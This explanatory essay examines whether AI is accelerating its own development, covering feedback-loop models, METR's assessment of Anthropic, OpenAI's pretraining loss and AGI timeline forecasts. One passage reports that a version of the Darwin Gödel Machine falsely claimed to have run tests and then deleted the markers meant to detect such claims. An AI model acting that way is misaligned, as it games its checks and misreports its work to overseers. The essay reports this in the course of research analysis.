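Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing power by the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, a growing population of AI researchers can keep progress going with a fixed amount of computing power, and an explosion only requires r to be above 1. If it is below 1, computing power eventually limits useful research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that even a fixed human staff would make ever faster progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl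 Wu, who derived these conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This suggests an elasticity of 2.58, so when the relative price of computing power halves, a company uses about six times as much of it per employee. If this is right, researchers' thinking can replace experiments quite easily.

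Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power. A test at nearly full size needs more computing as the leading models grow, so each test has become more expensive even though each calculation has become cheaper. This time they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra thought produces no extra progress without extra experiments.

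The data can't settle which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be off if it changed over the years.

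Eth and Davidson give several reasons why AI researchers might need less computing power. Better software lets each experiment run on less of it, and researchers can sometimes run small experiments instead of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. AI could also look for bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

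Small experiments may not be enough, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a study which found that better algorithms improved efficiency about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Some methods apparently help only at large scale, and with fixed hardware their benefits would run out. But developers may have found such methods because they expected bigger computers every year, and they might have looked for different ones if they had expected no growth.

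Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, only the remaining third of research effort grows with the number of AI researchers, so r is discounted to a third of its value. Their central estimate of r for language models drops from 1.9 to 0.6, and their other central estimates also end up below 1. They would rather see experiments than more calculations of this kind. A company could randomly assign research teams different computing budgets and compare how much they discover.

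A leading model can take months to train, which would slow a loop that needs a new model in every round. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, they could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time.

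### How strong the loop is now

The loop can sustain itself while people still do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues trace an improvement once around today's loop, which still includes people. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these three links gives the strength of the whole loop, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

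They put the link from research to algorithms at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measure the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's index of test results. For self-improvement not to die out, the remaining link would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

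The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers were too high, which would make the true value lower. But they also think each point now adds more than it used to, and the calculation doesn't cover the models released in autumn 2026.

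Even a loop above 1 may not stay there. If AI improves only one part of the training process, the other parts soon account for most of the cost, and progress stalls after what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

Acceleration might also be limited to the abilities that self-improvement needs. AI research could then speed up without a matching change in the rest of the economy.

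### Feedback too weak to sustain itself

A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows this with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If each infected person infects more than one other, an outbreak grows, and if each infects fewer than one, it shrinks. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI is:

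R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. (This σ is not the elasticity of substitution.) If R is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, and if R is below 1, its effect fades over successive rounds.

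Even a fading effect adds up over many improvements. In Burtsev's baseline case, which has no feedback, general AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, R never rises above about 0.2, far too low for the feedback to sustain itself, but general AI still arrives about 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence about 22 years earlier.

The later stage moves more because the feedback builds up as AI improves. Progress is roughly a quarter faster than it would be at the same level without feedback by the time general AI arrives, and over 40% faster by the time superintelligence arrives. The stretch between them is also much longer to begin with, at 72 years, so a similar percentage saves many more years.

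Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, and picked the strength of the feedback and the position of superintelligence on the scale to illustrate different possibilities, so these dates aren't forecasts. With much stronger feedback in the same model, general AI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. The model does show that an r or R below 1 rules out a self-sustaining explosion but not a substantial speed-up.

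Burtsev's model also distinguishes fast progress from self-reinforcing progress. A company that hires more people or buys more computers speeds up research without changing R. A loop whose R has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary growth, so a steep rise in test scores doesn't show which kind of progress is happening. The time from one system to the next also limits the speed. If R is 2 and each round takes six months, a small lead can double at most once every six months, however much research the company does.

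Companies also learn from one another. Suppose three companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.2 from each of the other two. Together they reach 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the industry can sustain an acceleration that none of them could sustain alone, and researchers who measure only one company could miss this.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Everything so far has held the number and quality of computers fixed, but both are growing quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year algorithms become about three times as efficient, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. AI could eventually drive all of this growth through three separate loops.

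In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data that go into the next model. This loop could be the fastest of the three because AI can repeat it without building anything physical. Davidson and colleagues estimate that r for this loop is about 1 or slightly higher, and give the loop about a 50% chance of speeding up on its own.

In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, which then run more or better AI. Returns to research have been much higher in chip design than in software. Thorstad cites an 18-fold rise in chip research, which is just over four doublings of effort. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times, which makes r about 5. Davidson and colleagues start from a similar figure for computing power per dollar. They lower it because chip research also needs equipment, raise it because better chips can train better models,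 and lower it again because chips are approaching physical limits. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1, and put the chance of acceleration at about 65%.

The chip production loop needs robots that can build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots in the same time, which gives an r of about 1. Any improvement in the robots would raise it further. Davidson and colleagues give this loop about an 80% chance of speeding up. It is the furthest from existing, since robots still fail at most household tasks.

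A loop with a high r can still be slow. A laboratory can use a better algorithm as soon as testing is done, but a new chip has to be manufactured, and a factory takes years to build. The loop most likely to speed up may therefore take the longest to start.

The loops can also reinforce one another. In Davidson and colleagues' analysis, the loops' r values add up, so a software loop at 0.6 and a chip design loop at 0.6 would each die out alone but speed up together. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design combined, and at about 90% for all three loops. These are rough judgements about what is technically possible, and they leave out regulation and deliberate decisions to slow down. The loops could also fail together, because r would be lower in all three if greater intelligence turned out to help little with research.

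A weaker version of the hardware loops already exists. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to build still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could in principle sustain an acceleration even if the software loop could not. The loop depends on people outside the laboratories, who have to buy the products, lend the money and let companies build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

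## How much AI now speeds up the development of AI

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI already adds to research. Companies and outside evaluators tried to measure this in 2025 and 2026. Their results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, depending on what they measured.

### Self-improvement in limited domains

The gain is easiest to measure when a system improves at one task and a computer can score the result. While AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in 2017, DeepMind's software regularly tested the newest version of its network against the best earlier version, and adopted the new one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games. After three days of training, which changed only the network's parameters, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

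DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, improves programs. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a second program that scores the result. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, the system runs and scores each edited version, and the better ones become starting points for further edits. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. It also sped up part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini thus helped shorten its own training, though halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of that size.

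The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the same month, rewrites its own code. It takes its name from an older theoretical design for a program that would change itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang's system tests each change on programming problems instead. It is a coding agent built around a language model, and it can rewrite everything, including its tools for editing files, except the model. It keeps earlier versions, even mediocre ones, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one.

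Over 80 rounds, the system's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. It improved less when the researchers kept the agent that wrote the changes fixed, so part of the gain came from self-improvement in the strict sense. A better language model would also have raised the score, but the system could not build one. When the researchers rewarded the system for no longer falsely claiming to have run tests, one version cheated by deleting the markers that their software used to detect the false claims.

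Anthropic repeats a similar test with each new model, asking it to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is striking progress on a fixed problem, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's own training became 52 times cheaper, since engineers have probably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code used there.

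### METR's trials with programmers

People still do much of AI research, so it also matters how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they had known for years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) collects the wide press coverage of this result.

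The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This error of about 40 percentage points is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

From August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One told METR (2026) that he withheld tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Withholding a few such tasks can hide the whole effect of AI. Suppose nine tasks take 4 hours each with or without AI, and a tenth takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI then cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%, but if the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial finds no saving.

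On the tasks that METR did get, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the newer models probably did speed developers up. Some tasks were also missing from the first trial, though the problem was milder. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks, as well as large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The participant also warned that it would be a mistake to cite that trial's result three months later.

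### Anthropic's figures about itself

Anthropic's published figures on its own use of AI include an eightfold rise in merged code, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for this estimate. If that share is right, and Claude did its part instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be higher, since Claude also helps with the work it doesn't lead.

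Outside researchers have criticised the staff surveys. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what exactly the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised another survey for its small sample and its wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

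Benzinga (2026) reported that by August the company was less confident in its estimate of the gain from AI, because the models were getting too good for its tests. The company's public risk report put the gain at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

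### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement comes from METR's stay at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff over those eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them itself.

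Its main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An index of this kind uses scores from many benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is, and places them all on one scale. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth since then.

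| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | around 2 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range reflects other choices, especially about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. That distribution matters because the index has no natural unit. If the gaps between the hardest tasks are larger than assumed, recent models have improved more than their scores show, and if the gaps are smaller, the acceleration could almost vanish. According to Brinsa, most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

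METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other companies could be misleading instead.

METR based its overall judgement partly on evidence it could not publish, and most, but not all, of the team agreed with the judgement. It applies to well-specified tasks, meaning ones that a computer or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

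METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about a fifth without AI. METR thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the gain came from AI.

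AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. According to METR, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data.

Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computers between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that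 conflict had reviewed this person's work.

The redactions affect the 80% figure most. Outsiders can compare the rise in test scores with public models' scores, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the rise to AI.

Anthropic's safety policy had already defined dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe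 from them was low.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied to METR in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced its reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak for anyone to credit them with that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, then sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup may therefore just be the gain from the same kind of training that OpenAI used for its reasoning models.

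The timing fits METR's own view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best. Defending METR's conclusion would require evidence that Anthropic couldn't have kept up its 2026 pace without AI's help. A steep trend line alone isn't enough, because OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 lasted without much help from AI.

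The progress of the public models could also be explained by a single jump, in which Anthropic gained a lot at once with its larger Mythos models and otherwise improved at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, Anthropic's own published figure, to 1.9. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. The data are too sparse to choose between these explanations, but most of them include some lasting acceleration.

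### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Cotra calculates how much in three steps.

AI progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

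Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and a company cannot run more experiments, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts the required gain at roughly tenfold. In informal polls in October, conducted through emoji reactions on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

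The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the programmers in its 2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. If it replaces them less easily than she assumes, even a tenfold gain in labour wouldn't be enough to explain the doubling, and something other than AI would be more likely to have caused much of it. Her calculation shows what must be true if METR is right, but it isn't a separate measurement of whether METR is right.

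### OpenAI's research agents and pretraining loss

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers often run several coding agents at once, contribute code faster and do more experiments. The company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than coding speed or the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide when to scale up a model or pause it.

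In November OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well each model, before any reinforcement learning, predicted text from OpenAI's own code that was not in its training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward. Based on the scaling law, one would expect the gains to keep shrinking.

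*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary cause than help from AI. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a model code-named Spud, around March 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud in much the same way. OpenAI also had more computers by then than its earlier training runs had used, so it could enlarge its models several times in quick succession.

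gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that anyone who credits AI has to rule it out first. The two explanations lead to different expectations. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas if AI was finding the improvements, the fast decline should last longer.

A model's work may also not improve as much as its loss does. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in December, notes that the measure leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but two capability indices, ECI and METR's MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. For example, a model might predict each word much better without getting much better at a long chain of reasoning.

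### Time horizons and tasks that need judgement

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. Horizons on software tasks took a little over six months to double from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about four months.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail, and for some of those it had only estimated how long a person would take. The newsletter Understanding AI warned at the time that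 the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how public models were tested on them in November. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

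The difference probably comes from reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly. The choice of a new research direction is harder to check, because the results may take months and depend on luck. This also limits what we can conclude from METR's assessment of Anthropic, because the benchmarks behind the doubling mostly consist of tasks with clear answers.

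### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam gives the most detailed sceptical reading of these data. He accepts that AI helps to improve AI, but estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. This implies that the loop now has 0.1 to 0.2 of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues, also in 2026, calculated a figure of about 0.6, roughly three to six times as high.

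Naam argued in September that progress showed no signs of runaway acceleration, though he concedes that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. METR published its assessment of Anthropic six weeks later. A doubled pace falls short of runaway acceleration, but it counts against the idea that the feedback loop had no noticeable effect. Naam thinks it is irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the evidence when it expects AI to double its pace of progress.

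Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also compares benchmarks with real work. Forecasters often estimate the time horizons of new models from their index scores. Naam reports that this gives 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate for the best models of 1 September. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on tasks inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes). When he compares estimates for the same models, the gaps are smaller but still large, at 33 and 41 times. The OpenAI data come from a November sequel to the company's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured where its agents' performance remained uneven.

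Naam discusses several objections himself. The index may be a poor way to estimate horizons, and Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of its rivals. Some of the tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks had no solution as described, even a perfect model would succeed only 75% of the time, so it could not have an 80% horizon of any length.

A short horizon at 80% also matters less when people can check the results quickly. Suppose an agent succeeds in only 30% of its attempts at a day-long task, but a researcher can tell in ten minutes whether the result is right. On average, the agent will need a little over three attempts to complete the task, and the researcher will spend about half an hour checking them. Such agents could speed up research a great deal even if their 80% horizon is only minutes long. They would help much less with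 work that takes as long to check as to do, and Naam is right that benchmarks underrepresent such work.

### Signs that would point to a self-sustaining loop

AI can double the pace of research without starting a self-sustaining loop. The most direct sign of such a loop would be progress that keeps getting faster while hiring and spending on computers grow no faster than before. If the doubling was a single change, AECI would keep rising at its recent rate, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year. In a self-sustaining loop, it would rise by more each year. The published data show one change of slope and only a year of results after it.

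A steady but faster pace could still involve some feedback. If Cotra is right that ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at twice the old rate. That would be a feedback loop with an r below 1, which would offset the growing difficulty without making progress accelerate further.

The timing of the acceleration could help show whether AI is causing it. If so, progress should pick up some months after researchers get a much better model, a pattern that steady hiring would not produce. METR recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which can be well before the public hears of it. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between staff getting a model and its effect on later ones, so this test needs several generations of models.

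Companies could also run experiments that randomly assign comparable research teams either the newest agents or those from six months earlier, with the same number of people and computers. The teams would have to work on assigned projects, since METR's follow-up trial failed partly because developers chose which tasks to submit. If the newer agents barely improved the teams' results, the feedback would be weak, however much code the agents wrote. If each generation improved results by a larger percentage than the last, the feedback would be getting stronger.

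Another sign to watch is which tasks still need people. AI research was not fully autonomous in October 2026. A self-sustaining loop could exist even so, but needing people to choose research directions could hold it back. An AI-designed test that METR's staff wanted to use would therefore be better evidence that the loop is strengthening than another large rise in lines of code.

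## Forecasts of when general and superior AI would arrive

Forecasters disagree about how far AI's help with research will go, so they also disagree about when general AI will arrive. As of late 2026, their forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century. They get these dates by surveying experts, extending trends, simulating growth or writing detailed scenarios. The best-known early dates came from individuals.

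### Simon's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1985 the most successful AI programs were narrow expert systems such as XCON. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. They had some grounds for optimism, since they had already written a program that proved theorems in logic. However, they were generalising from successes on small problems and had no measure of how much work remained.

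The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on the falling price of computing. In books published in 1999 and 2005, he extended the price trend and compared it with his estimate that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a machine to pass for a person in a long written conversation by 2029. He predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when the machine intelligence created each year would be about a billion times all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He repeated both dates in 2024.

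Kurzweil's price trend gives the year when enough hardware becomes cheap, but not the year when somebody will know how to program it. He expected that knowledge to come largely from studying the brain. His date of 2029 looked far too early for a long time, but several researchers who follow the newest models closely now give earlier dates.

### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to 549 people, including the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and got 170 replies. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

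AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a much larger survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. The 2,778 researchers who answered had all published at leading conferences. The survey team asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

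| | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better could do every job better. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only what would be feasible. Respondents probably read "occupation" as something other than a list of tasks, perhaps picturing a surgeon or a teacher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap as evidence that wording strongly affects answers, and warns that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

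The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and then merges the curves. If half of the respondents give a 90% chance by 2035 and the other half give 10%, the average is 50%, even though no respondent holds that view.

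Researchers' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that people surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076. VentureBeat reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which time ChatGPT was released, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues have also asked about individual tasks. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to translate languages by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, write a bestseller by 2049 and perform surgery by 2053. Chatbots were writing passable essays by 2023. Waymo's trouble on freeways suggests that the truck date may be too early.

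The newest large survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the panel's eighth round, held in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's median date for AGI as 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

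That median is close to the 2023 forecast for all tasks, although models had improved greatly in the meantime. But the two forecasts use different definitions, and the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The panel's experts also disagreed widely. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

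### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones than AGI. The first is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, show how to date it from three numbers:

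- how much AI speeds up engineers now (Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2 times)
- how long the gain takes to double (5 months)
- how large a speed-up an automated coder would give (20 times).

The gain is the speed-up minus one, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each that is 21 months, so starting from August 2026 the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Small changes in the inputs move the date a long way:

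| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |

All four rows are defensible. Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at 4 times in April 2026, while METR's follow-up trial suggested at most 1.2 times and probably missed some of the effect. The doubling time comes mainly from staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Lifland and colleagues reply that people who always exaggerate by the same amount would still report roughly the right trend. That is reasonable, but enthusiasm for coding agents also grew during those months, so the exaggeration may have grown too.

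The group previously relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo had required it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by more than six months.

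### Simulating the feedback

A trend line leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own improvement, so the AI Futures Project also uses a growth model, which is related to the feedback-loop formulas but more detailed. In the model, more effective compute makes AI better at coding and at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Both speed up research, which produces more effective compute. Each run of the simulation uses slightly different assumptions, so thousands of runs give a spread of dates. Since August, better methods in the simulation have taken effect only at the next training run, which makes very fast takeoffs rarer.

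In November the group used the model to interpret METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They then kept only the simulated histories in which AI had produced that speed-up by November 2026. The median arrival date for the superhuman AI researcher in those histories is February 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

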